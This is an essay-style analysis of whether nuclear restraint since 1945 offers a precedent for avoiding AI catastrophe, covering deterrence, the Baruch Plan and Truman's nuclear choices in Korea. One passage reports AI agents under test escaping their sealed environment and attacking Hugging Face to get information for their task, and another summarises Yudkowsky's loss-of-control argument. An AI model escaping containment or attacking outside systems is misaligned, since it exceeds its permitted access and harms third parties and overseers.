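# Nuclear restraint since 1945 as a precedent for avoiding an AI catastrophe

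## The argument from nuclear history, and the terms it uses

The United States used nuclear weapons in war twice, at Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and at Nagasaki three days later. No state has done so since, a period that reached 81 years in August 2026. Few people in the early decades of the nuclear age expected this. The novelist C. P. Snow wrote in the *New York Times* in 1960 that thermonuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), the economist Thomas Schelling recalled that nobody seemed to find the forecast extravagant.

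Some writers on artificial intelligence take hope from this record. They reason that people saw what a technology capable of destroying them could do and then held back from using it, so perhaps they can hold back with AI too. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* says comparisons between the two technologies are now ubiquitous in government rhetoric, policy debate and the press. Many of these comparisons are warnings. *„Norocul se poate epuiza”. Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea*, a report by the Romanian news outlet Digi24 on a *Foreign Affairs* analysis of the nuclear analogy, cites Elon Musk's remark that AI is much more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Those who make the hopeful argument also compare the dangers, but they add that nuclear restraint has lasted so far.

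### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Nuclear weapons are a technology that could end civilisation.
2. The destruction of two cities showed what the technology does.
3. Leaders and publics changed their beliefs about it.
4. Decades of restraint followed.
5. Advanced AI poses a comparable danger.
6. So a comparable correction is possible with AI.

The argument concludes only that people can restrain a technology of this kind. A single precedent can show that, but it gives almost no indication of how often they would succeed.

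The first premise depends on how the weapon works. In a chain reaction, a neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei. Only fissile material, meaning certain forms of uranium and plutonium, can sustain an explosive reaction of this kind. A state has to enrich uranium in large plants or breed plutonium in reactors, and inspectors can count and trace much of the output. Knowledge is a smaller obstacle than material. CERN Courier recounts that the physicists Leo Szilard and James Franck were prominent among the scientists who warned that the ideas behind the bomb would not stay secret and that many nations could build one if they obtained the material. Schelling thought that even a terrorist group with enough fissile material would still need many scientists, technologists and machinists working in seclusion for months.

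An early atomic bomb could destroy a city, but the claim that nuclear war could end civilisation rests on the later arsenals, and some strategists rejected it. Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation calculated in 1960 that a war with the Soviet Union might kill up to 160 million Americans. He still maintained, as recounted in Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, that most survivors and their descendants could lead normal and happy lives. If Kahn was right, restraint has averted mass slaughter rather than the end of civilisation, and the precedent is a somewhat weaker guide to dangers that nobody would survive.

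The second and third premises predate the bombings. The historian Alex Wellerstein explains in *Martian Perspectives* (2012) that Szilard wanted his fellow physicist Edward Teller to agree that the United States should not use the bomb without warning. Teller declined in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, dated 4 July 1945. He wrote that the only hope was to put the facts before the people, which might convince everybody that the next war would be fatal, and that for this purpose "actual combat use might even be the best thing." Szilard and Franck feared that military use would instead set a dangerous precedent and deprive the United States and Britain of the moral advantage they needed to bring about international agreements.

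Teller saw no chance of outlawing any single weapon and expected no agreement to help, so he hoped for an end to war itself. His forecast was wrong, since wars continued but no country used nuclear weapons in them. The change in belief was specific to nuclear weapons, and it came early. In 1953 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, was already complaining of a "taboo" that he wanted to remove. By the fortieth anniversary of the bombings, the physicist Alvin Weinberg, whom Schelling quotes, saw in the commemorations a "sanctification of Hiroshima", in which the bombing was taking on the force of a religious event. Weinberg thought this was among the most hopeful developments of the nuclear era.

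In the fourth premise, "nuclear restraint" means the whole pattern of not using or acquiring nuclear weapons, and of limiting or reducing them. President Kennedy estimated in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might become nuclear powers within a decade. There are now nine, according to Digi24.

Scholars distinguish several motives that could produce such a pattern. A nuclear taboo is a shared belief that using the weapons is wrong or unthinkable, whatever the military advantage. A tradition of non-use is a habit that rests more on reputation and self-interest than on moral prohibition. Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a response that would harm the actor more than the act would benefit it, and it can operate without a taboo or a tradition.

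The logic of deterrence fits in one line. Suppose a government would gain G from a nuclear attack and would lose C if its victim struck back, and suppose it puts the probability of retaliation at p. The attack is a bad bargain as long as

p × C > G.

If an attacker could destroy all the victim's weapons in a first strike, p would be close to zero and the threat would lose its force. Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack, keeps p high. Countries commonly get it by putting missiles on submarines, which are hard to find. When both sides have this capability, starting a nuclear war destroys the side that starts it. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) says it began limiting great-power conflict in the late 1950s.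 In 1953 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first bombs, compared the two sides to scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. Kluth returns to this comparison in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*.

The fifth premise concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers train such a system by having computers adjust a vast set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model performs well on large quantities of data. Training takes a great deal of compute, meaning chips and processing capacity. The finished model is a set of files that anyone who has them can copy. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that works autonomously and outperforms people at most economic activities. Superintelligence would greatly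 exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual work.

Writers who fear an AI catastrophe usually have one of two dangers in mind. The first is misuse, in which people use AI to do harm. The computer scientist Stephen Casper, in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), says that companies and government institutes worry mainly about biological, chemical and cyber risks. Hackers have already used AI in attacks. Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* describes a group that used models from three companies against more than 400 financial targets in Latin America.

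Loss of human control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argues for a strong form of this worry: a sufficiently capable system with even a moderate channel to the outside world would easily gain overpowering capabilities that no longer depend on human infrastructure, possibly too fast for people to react. A much smaller failure of control occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sealed environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to obtain information for their task.

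The evidence for nuclear danger differs in kind from the evidence for AI danger. By August 1945 anyone could see what one bomb did to a city, and could work out much of what more bombs would do by simple arithmetic. The claim that AI is comparably dangerous still rests largely on the judgement of experts, including the heads of AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Anthropic's prospectus for investors warns of a possible "existential threat to humanity". Company heads have commercial reasons to describe their products as powerful, but a warning of extinction is unlikely to help sell shares.

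### A vivid example, or new institutions

Two short pieces make the argument, each emphasising a different cause. One of them, *AI Hiroshima (Does A Vivid Example Of Destruction Forestall Apocalypse?)*, appeared as a response to Yudkowsky on LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI risk. It argues that the Cold War would have been more likely to become open war if no atomic bomb had ever fallen on a city, because people who had never seen such horror would have found it easier to imagine using the weapons. The writer acknowledges that this belief is "based solely on priors", without extensive research.

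The writer then asks whether an AI disaster that humanity survived would raise the chance of surviving AGI. Such a disaster could involve a military system or a trading program that crashes world finance. The writer says this is not a policy proposal, and concludes that after such a disaster people should be slightly more confident that they live in a world where humanity survives.

That last step is an inference from evidence, and it has a condition that the post leaves unstated. Write S for long-run survival and D for a visible but survivable AI disaster. By Bayes' rule, observing D should raise confidence in S only if

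P(D | S) > P(D | not S).

In other words, disasters of this sort must be more common in histories that end well than in histories that end badly. Yudkowsky's scenario supports this condition, because a world destroyed in a single sudden step has no earlier disaster to warn it. But a disaster is also evidence that AI is dangerous and that safeguards are poor, and both are more likely in histories that end badly. People may also learn the wrong lesson, that they can recover from AI disasters. The nuclear record does not establish which effect is larger.

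Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, made a similar forecast in late 2026. He told the *Guardian* that an AI "Chernobyl" might come that year or the next, according to 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026). He had in mind a worldwide power cut or a week-long collapse of payment systems, and he expected that the world would recover and that its leaders might come to their senses. *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, warned governments against waiting for an "AI Hiroshima" before they act.

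The hopeful policy version of the argument does not depend on a new disaster. In September 2023, *TIME* published *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, an essay by Andrea Miotti, then head of governance and strategy at the AI company Conjecture. Miotti writes that the "blast radius" of technology became global in 1945 and that governments responded by building institutions. He names CERN, the European physics laboratory, which he dates to an agreement among 11 countries in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to monitor uranium and limit the spread of nuclear weapons. He says these and other institutions helped humanity survive the next 70 years.

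Miotti wants a counterpart for AI, called the Multilateral AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and it would share a breakthrough only after demonstrating that it was safe. Everyone else would be banned from training systems above a set amount of compute, a global ban he likens to the international handling of uranium. Most AI research would go on as before. He expects that the consortium could be careful because it would have no competitors.

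The history he cites gives his proposal less support than it needs. CERN's task, in the words he quotes, was research "of a purely fundamental nature", so it is hard to see how it prevented the use of nuclear weapons. The IAEA more plausibly contributed to restraint, but it opened twelve years after Hiroshima, so its inspections could not have caused the earlier restraint.

### Global catastrophe and local atrocities

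Both pieces measure success by the absence of a global catastrophe, meaning an event that ends civilisation or comes close to it. By that measure, the nuclear record counts as a success so far, even though it includes terrible things. A local atrocity here means mass suffering that restraint did not prevent but that humanity as a whole survived. "Local" refers to how widely the harm spread, not how grave it was.

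The Nobel Prize's *Presentation Speech 2024* (2024) estimates that the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed 120,000 people immediately, and that a comparable number died of burns and radiation injuries in the following months and years. Many of the nearly 650,000 survivors lived with illness, trauma and stigma. States also fought wars with other weapons, in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan among other places. Nuclear testing did harm too. Setsuko Thurlow, who survived Hiroshima as a girl, named Moruroa, Ekker, Semipalatinsk, Maralinga and Bikini in *International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN)* (2017) as places whose lands and seas the tests irradiated.

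The same measure is very permissive when applied to AI. Casper and his co-authors count an AI-enabled terrorist attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. An attack a thousand times deadlier would still be local by this measure. Someone can therefore accept the whole argument and still expect AI to kill a great many people. The argument also does not justify causing or permitting a disaster for its educational value. Teller comes close to that idea in his letter, and the LessWrong writer explicitly declines to turn it into a policy.

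### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who cite the nuclear precedent often combine three claims: that restraint happened, that the shock of 1945 caused it, and that a similar shock would produce restraint with AI.

The argument's best-supported claim is that restraint happened, since it is documented that no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945 and that few states have acquired them. But a nuclear war may simply not have happened yet.

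Archives cannot directly show whether the shock caused the restraint, because that depends on what would have happened without it. Schelling offers the most useful evidence. The occasions of non-use he examines, from Korea to Afghanistan, all concerned possible targets without nuclear weapons of their own, so fear of direct retaliation cannot fully explain them, and something like a taboo helps explain the rest. Some of those targets did have nuclear-armed allies, however. Between the United States and the Soviet Union, he gives the larger role to fear of retaliation, which would exist even if nobody had ever bombed a city. Restraint in acquiring weapons often had more ordinary causes. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under heavy American pressure, Digi24 notes, and Sweden and Switzerland dropped theirs because of the cost.

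Schelling also doubted that the shock of 1945 would have been enough by itself to prevent further use of nuclear weapons. If Truman had used the bomb again in Korea, or Nixon had used it in Vietnam, the horror might have deepened the aversion to the weapons, or they might have come to look like effective instruments of war. Schelling said we do not know which. If he was right, the bombings of 1945 gave leaders a reason for restraint, but their later decisions not to use the weapons also helped to establish it.

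Whether the cause of nuclear restraint would also produce restraint with AI depends on how alike the two technologies are. Participants in a workshop reported on by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) pointed out that states developed and tightly controlled nuclear technology, while private firms drive AI research. In 2023, firms built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). A change of heart among a few heads of state could prevent the use of nuclear weapons, but with AI, company boards and anyone holding a copy of a capable model would also have to change their minds.

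Of the two AI dangers, misuse more closely resembles the nuclear case. It involves a person who decides to do harm, and fear, shame or habit can stop such a person, as they may have stopped presidents and generals. A system beyond human control might not respond to any of these. The superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads and refrained from firing them. If Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, that kind of restraint would come too late, because the dangerous act would be building the system.

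## 1945 to 1949: the shock of Hiroshima and the failure of international control

Between 1945 and 1949, when the bombings were recent and only the United States had the bomb, governments discussed whether any country should build nuclear weapons at all. If a shocking demonstration is enough to make people give up a dangerous technology, it should have worked best in those years.

### The bombings and their reception

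Nobody knows how many people the two bombs killed. *Long-term Radiation-Related Health Effects in a Unique Human Population* (2011) gives 90,000 to 120,000 deaths by the end of 1945 in Hiroshima, which had about 330,000 civilians, and 60,000 to 80,000 in Nagasaki, which had about 280,000. The cities' own estimates are about 140,000 and 74,000. Atomic Archive's *How Many Were killed?* cites a 1967 United Nations report whose much lower figures, 78,000 and 27,000, leave out the missing. Most victims died of blast and burns. Thomas's *Deaths from radiation-induced cancer amongst the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bomb survivors* attributes about 20,000 deaths to acute radiation poisoning.

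Estimates of the death toll vary widely, partly because the Japanese government did not know how many people were in the cities. White Sands Missile Range Museum's *Special Mission 16* (2024) attributes this to evacuations, commuting, troop movements, and the forced labourers whom Japan had brought from Korea and China. Officials began a ground survey of Nagasaki only on 17 September. The prefecture counted 21,172 dead and missing at the end of August and 25,677 in October, and an American naval mission reported 45,000 in December.

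Americans first heard of the bomb from their government. According to Prologue Magazine, officials prepared a presidential statement in advance, and President Truman approved it from the Potsdam conference on condition that nobody release it before 2 August. On 12 August the government published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. News of what the weapon had done to people spread more slowly. The occupation authorities in Japan censored reporting on the bombings from September 1945. John Hersey's *Hiroshima*, which follows six survivors, appeared in the *New Yorker* at the end of August 1946. Scientific American's *Historian Contemplates Ugly Reality of Hiroshima and Nagasaki* calls Hersey's account the best way to appreciate suffering that many photographs of the bombings do not show.

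By then the United States had already drafted and presented its plan for controlling the bomb, so Hersey's book cannot have inspired it. The plan probably owed more to Americans' fear of an atomic attack on their own country. In *One World or None*, an essay collection from early 1946, leading scientists warned Americans what atomic war would do to their cities. When General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, said at a public hearing in late 1945 that an atomic war would "only" cause 40 million American casualties, the audience was aghast.

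*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the period for lessons about AI and other technologies, collects polls showing that the public reaction was mixed. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought that the country could not keep it for long. In October, 67 per cent wanted the powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17 per cent favoured control through the UN Security Council. In 1947 a majority believed that the bomb made war less likely. A majority was also willing to start an atomic war, so the nuclear taboo that Dulles complained about in 1953 had not yet taken hold.

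### The president takes the decision

The atomic bombing order of 25 July 1945 named four target cities and directed the air force to drop additional bombs on them "as soon as made ready" (*Handy to Spaatz, National Archives (July 25, 1945)*, from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office). The air force therefore needed no new decision from Truman before it bombed Nagasaki.

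Groves told the army chief of staff, George Marshall, on 10 August that a third bomb would be ready to drop in the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August, according to the Marshall Foundation's *Not to Be Released ... Without Express Authority from the President* (2023). Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release it over Japan without the president's express authority. That same day, Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing. The President and the Bomb's *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)* cites the diary of Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, who recorded that Truman stopped because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was "too horrible".

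The horror of the bombings led Truman to reserve the decision on any further atomic attack for himself. This is the most direct evidence that the horror restrained a leader, but it did not restrain him for long. On 14 August, hours before he learned of Japan's surrender, Truman told a British diplomat that he had "no alternative" but to order a third attack. According to National Geographic (2020), several more would very likely have followed if the war had lasted a few more days.

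The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, kept the bomb out of military hands in peacetime as well, by creating a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to take custody of the weapons and run the plants that made them. Supporters of civilian control nearly lost. A rival bill would have given the armed forces a far larger role, and support for it grew in February 1946 when newspapers reported that Soviet spies had penetrated the atomic programme. Truman stopped backing civilian control for a time. The argument continued after the law passed, and Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* lists the later "custody dispute" among the main episodes of Truman's dealings with the bomb. The law also did not limit how a president could use the weapons. When the National Security Council drew up a policy on atomic warfare in 1948, it avoided the question of whether the United States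 would use them first, because it did not want to upset the public.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

The idea of international control is older than Hiroshima. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and to negotiate before an arms race began. Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing a crime. That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, predicted that the lead over other countries would last three or four years at most, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts. They wanted an international body with powers of inspection. But Bohr, Bush and Conant were insiders, and no government adopted their view until the public knew about the bomb.

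In December 1945 the Soviet Union agreed to create a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and a month later the State Department set up a committee to write an American proposal. Its leaders were Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public electricity authority. Oppenheimer drafted much of the committee's report, which it finished in March 1946.

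The committee began with the problem that the same uranium and plants could serve power stations or bombs. If each country ran its own plants and promised to use them peacefully, inspectors would have to detect every diversion of material, and the committee did not believe they could. It proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, rather than individual countries, should carry out the dangerous work. The authority would own the world's uranium mines, refineries and fissile material, and would take over the American plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Countries could do research and run power stations under its licence and inspection.

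Ownership by the Authority would make cheating easier to detect. If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, inspectors who found anyone else running one would not need to prove what it was for. The Authority would also do its own research, including on explosives, because inspectors who fell behind the science might fail to recognise a new route to a bomb.

The committee wanted to spread the Authority's plants among several countries in a "strategic balance", so that no single power would hold all of them if the arrangement collapsed. It said much less about punishment. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on transparency and cooperation rather than on immediate penalties. In effect, the plan offered its members early warning. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would see it happen and would have plants of their own.

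The committee wrongly assumed that it could make power station fuel unsuitable for bombs by "denaturing" it, which meant mixing the uranium or plutonium with another form of the same element. Chemical methods cannot separate two forms of one element, so a country would have found it hard to purify the fuel for a bomb. But the committee acknowledged in its report that a large technical effort could undo the mixing, and other scientists attacked the idea within weeks. Without denaturing, it was much harder to draw the line between safe and dangerous activities. The committee also did not say, probably on purpose, whether the United Nations would destroy the existing American bombs or keep them.

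### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and changed it. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority and its monopoly on dangerous plants and explosives research, but left more of the mining and refining to private companies and made punishment central.

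Baruch wanted the treaty to set penalties in advance for five offences: possessing or using a bomb, possessing or separating material suitable for one, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. He also wanted to suspend the veto, which let any of the five great powers block action in the Security Council. He argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left no time for extended debate.

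He left the exact stages for the treaty to settle, but the broad order was clear:

1. Countries would adopt a charter that gave the Authority its powers.
2. The Authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's.
3. It would take control of materials and dangerous plants in stages, and the United States would hand over its own activities as each stage required.
4. Once the whole system was working and the penalties were in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and give the Authority its full knowledge of how to produce atomic energy.

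Wallace pointed out this difficulty in a letter to Truman that July. He wrote that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would reveal both at once, and the United States would then decide whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this sequence as a hidden American veto, since the United States could have withdrawn after the survey, keeping its bombs and knowing more about where Soviet targets were.

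The formal veto, which Baruch attacked, mattered little by comparison. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and no vote in the Security Council could stop them. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

The Spectator (1946), a British weekly, responded to his speech by calling for "a truce to great speeches" and for close factual study. It added that someone would have to keep reminding the public how important the question was in the meantime, though Hiroshima had been bombed only ten months earlier.

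On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban the making and use of atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Two committees under the Security Council would then organise the exchange of scientific information and see that countries kept the agreement. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Like the American proposal, this one required the other side to make the first irreversible concession. Only the United States had bombs to destroy, so it would have disarmed before it had any means of knowing what the Soviet Union was building.

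The Soviet position softened in the autumn, at least on paper. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway traces the change through Stalin's cables with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. A scientific adviser had warned in October that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 9 November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system.

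This did not bring the two sides together. On 31 December ten members of the Commission voted to adopt a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. OSTI's account calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947, which describes the state of the talks better than the claim in *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 forum post, that the haggling lasted until 1949. By mid-1947 even Oppenheimer was asking the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

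### Why the plan got a hearing, and why it failed

The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb, so its offer to give the weapon up on any terms is still surprising. Zaidi and Dafoe explain the offer by four conditions. Officials and the public expected atomic bombs to destroy cities in the next major war. The world war had made people doubt that ordinary politics could keep the peace. Governments were already founding new bodies such as the United Nations. The atomic scientists, who had enormous prestige, lobbied for control. Hiroshima accounts for the fear of atomic attack and for much of the scientists' lobbying. The doubts about ordinary politics and the founding of new bodies came from the world war, so a similar shock in more settled times might produce a less ambitious response.

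Support for the plan was also weaker than it looked. Many influential people backed negotiations because negotiating was popular, or because they expected the talks to fail and wanted the Soviet Union to take the blame. Baruch and his team preferred no deal to one that required a real concession, since they believed the United States would stay ahead for decades. Groves, who usually said that a Soviet bomb was twenty years away, encouraged this belief. His confidence rested on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, so few people knew enough to contradict him.

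Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes for the failure of international control. One was that even sincere negotiators would have struggled to design inspections that revealed enough to reassure one side without exposing the other to attack. In 1946, the least inspection the Americans would accept was probably more than the Soviets could tolerate. The Americans wanted to know about every mine and plant in the Soviet Union, and the same information could have been used to choose targets. Growing quarrels over Eastern Europe, Turkey and Iran made both governments more suspicious.

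A simpler explanation is that Stalin would have refused any plan. In August 1945 he had launched a crash programme to build the bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The Soviet concession on inspection in November 1946 makes more sense as an attempt to improve a weak public position than as a sign that Stalin would have accepted a plan. Holloway's documents do not show that he wanted or expected an agreement, and the new inspection bodies would have belonged to the Security Council, where he had a veto.

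Zaidi and Dafoe accept most of this, and they too doubt that better diplomacy would have been enough. They think success would have required something like Stalin's early death or two powers of equal strength. Even so, the evidence does not show that Stalin would have refused any plan. Gromyko added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. Stalin's refusal therefore rested partly on what he expected the Americans to do, and the Baruch Plan gave him little reason to change his mind, because it allowed them to go on making bombs until the last stage. Nobody ever offered him terms under which the United States would disarm early, and it is hard to imagine an American president who could have.

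### The end of the monopoly

Both countries continued their programmes throughout the talks. Zaidi and Dafoe put the American stockpile at about 7 bombs at the end of 1946, 13 at the end of 1947, 50 in 1948 and more than 100 in 1949. Secrecy hid these numbers even from people who needed them. In January 1946, military planners drew up a plan to attack 17 Soviet cities that required 196 bombs. When Lilienthal showed Truman an inventory in 1947, the president was visibly shocked at how few bombs there were.

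These years are a rare test of restraint, because the Soviet Union could not have answered a nuclear attack in kind. Several American generals and newspaper columnists called for a preventive war before it could, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell did too, according to a man who heard him speak. Zaidi and Dafoe give mostly practical reasons why it never happened. The public was tired of war, the United States had few bombs, planners did not know where the Soviet plants were, and the Soviet army could have occupied much of Europe in reply. Officials also felt no urgency, because they thought they had many years left before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Some considered a preventive war contrary to American principles, but that objection to starting a war would have applied whatever the weapon. The horror of Hiroshima may have added to the public's reluctance, but it was hardly the main reason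 the government held back.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The test surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners, although in 1944 Bush and Conant had estimated the date to within about a year. Soviet spies had helped the bomb project, and so had the Smyth Report, which the Soviet secret police translated and printed in 30,000 copies.

By 1949, the shock of Hiroshima had changed who could order a nuclear attack and had persuaded a government to propose, sincerely or not, that no country should own the bomb. But it had produced no agreement to limit the bomb. Governments had also learned that the bomb worked and that a great power without one was at a disadvantage. After Hiroshima, Stalin sped up his programme and Britain restarted its own.

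## 1950 to 1973: wars in which nuclear weapons were considered and not used

In June 1950, ten months after the first Soviet test, North Korea invaded South Korea, and the United States entered the war to defend the South. The Americans had nearly 300 atomic bombs, and neither North Korea nor China had any. Over the next two decades, the United States fought, or came close to fighting, several opponents that could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald agrees with Schelling that fear of retaliation alone cannot explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons against such opponents.

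These wars are still an imperfect test, because America's enemies were allied with the Soviet Union. By 1950 the Soviets could plausibly bomb Japan, though they could reach American cities only by one-way flights or by smuggling weapons into harbours. The reasons officials gave at the time are therefore the best guide to what restrained them.

### Korea under Truman

At a meeting on 25 June 1950, the first evening of the Korean War, Truman asked whether American aircraft could destroy Soviet bases near Korea. The air force chief, Hoyt Vandenberg, said they could if they used atomic bombs, and Truman ordered plans for such an attack in case the Soviet Union joined the war. Nobody at the meeting objected, according to *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (Dingman 1988).

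In July the American commander, General Douglas MacArthur, told Vandenberg that he saw "a unique use for the atomic bomb" in cutting off Chinese troops if they entered Korea. At the end of that month Truman sent ten bombers to Guam carrying atomic bombs without their fissile cores. The *New York Times* reported that bombers were on their way, probably because the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, wanted China to know. China still entered the war that autumn, and Dingman found no proof that its leaders had understood the signal.

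Staff officers and diplomats had meanwhile studied whether to use the bomb in Korea itself. One army study concluded that the bomb was worth more as an unused threat than it would be after an attack on a remote peninsula, where the results were doubtful. The State Department's planners would accept its use only if Soviet or Chinese forces entered the war and the bomb was expected to bring decisive success.

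Late in November Chinese troops drove back the American-led United Nations army, which met the first half of that condition. On 30 November a reporter asked Truman whether the steps he might take included the atomic bomb. Truman replied that they included every weapon the country had, and then said, "There has always been active consideration of its use" (Truman Library, 1950). He called the bomb a terrible weapon that should not be used on innocent men, women and children. A few questions later he said the military commander in the field would have charge of the bomb. The White House had to explain the same day that only the president could authorise an atomic attack, and that he had not done so.

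The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, announced that he was flying to Washington. According to the American diplomat Philip Jessup's *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*, Truman told Attlee on 7 December that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing, and Truman said no, because writing down a man's word did not make it any better.

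Truman's advisers had told him to make no commitment that restricted the United States, and they now set about undoing his promise to Attlee. Robert Lovett, the deputy secretary of defense, reminded him how much senators had resented a wartime agreement that required British consent. The communiqué, quoted in the *1952 FRUS Staff Study* (The President and the Bomb, 1952), mentioned only Truman's hope that world conditions would never call for using the bomb and his desire to keep Attlee informed. The British deleted the original promise from the minutes they exchanged with the Americans but kept it in their own files. *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation* (Jones, 2011) follows the argument to 1954, with British governments pressing for a formal agreement and the Americans determined to decide alone. Britain never had a veto in these years, but American officials had to consider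 the damage to the alliance whenever they discussed using the bomb.

Military leaders were reluctant to use the bomb in Korea. They doubted that bombs exploding in the air would do much damage to small, scattered units. After the Chinese arrived in large numbers, the joint planners could find only a defensive use for the bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted Attlee told that they had "no intention" of using it except to protect an evacuation or prevent a major disaster. Curtis LeMay, who commanded the nuclear bombers, opposed using them in Korea. In December, even MacArthur advised postponing any decision, and in January he refused to consider a proposal to bring atomic weapons forward to cover a retreat.

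In mid-November 1950, State Department officials argued that using the bomb would shatter unity in the United Nations, cost the United States respect in Asia and perhaps bring war with China. In *Keeping a Tight Lid on Pandora's Box*, a review of Tannenwald's book for the Arms Control Association, William Burr recounts that some of them feared a second atomic attack on an Asian people would put the "mark of Cain" on the country for years. When an official called the bomb America's "political ace" in January 1951, Acheson replied that threatening to use it would frighten the allies to death without worrying the Soviets.

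Three months later, on 6 April, Truman took his most serious nuclear step. After reports of a Soviet and Chinese build-up, he decided to send bombers across the Pacific with nine complete atomic bombs. The United States had not sent a nuclear weapon abroad since 1945. He told the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission that the air force did not have permission to drop them and must not waste them on the Korean peninsula.

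Dingman argues that domestic politics played a large part in this decision. Truman was about to dismiss MacArthur, who had publicly challenged his policy of keeping the war limited, and he needed the Joint Chiefs' support. Sending the bombs showed them that he objected to MacArthur's conduct and not to their strategy. It also gave their chairman, Omar Bradley, an argument for the dismissal, since Washington had to be able to trust a general who might soon command atomic operations. MacArthur's successor, Matthew Ridgway, received qualified authority to launch atomic strikes if the enemy mounted a major air attack from outside Korea. No such attack came, and the bombs returned to the United States in late June.

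Truman seems to have meant what he said about women and children, since he often repeated the thought in private. But he also gave a general conditional authority to use the bomb, which he would probably not have done if he had regarded it as unthinkable. The American public was not holding him back either, since a majority favoured atomic attacks in Korea in November 1951, according to the Small Wars Journal.

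The lack of good targets was an obstacle, though planners did not regard it as permanent. A 1951 study, summarised in the Nautilus Institute's *Tactical employment of atomic weapons*, examined where to strike Chinese units, at what height to explode the bomb and how to protect friendly troops. The shortage of weapons also mattered less as the war went on, because the stockpile had grown to about 1,600 by June 1953.

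The other restraints were concern about allies and the risk of a wider war. Tannenwald argues that Truman's advisers were divided over how likely escalation was, so fear of it cannot explain much of his restraint. Burr replies in his Arms Control Association review that Acheson was the adviser Truman listened to, and that Acheson was worried about escalation. Burr's argument is stronger. Truman's restraint in Korea seems to have come mostly from caution about allies and the Soviet Union, with moral reluctance making the cautious choice easier.

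### Eisenhower and the Korean armistice

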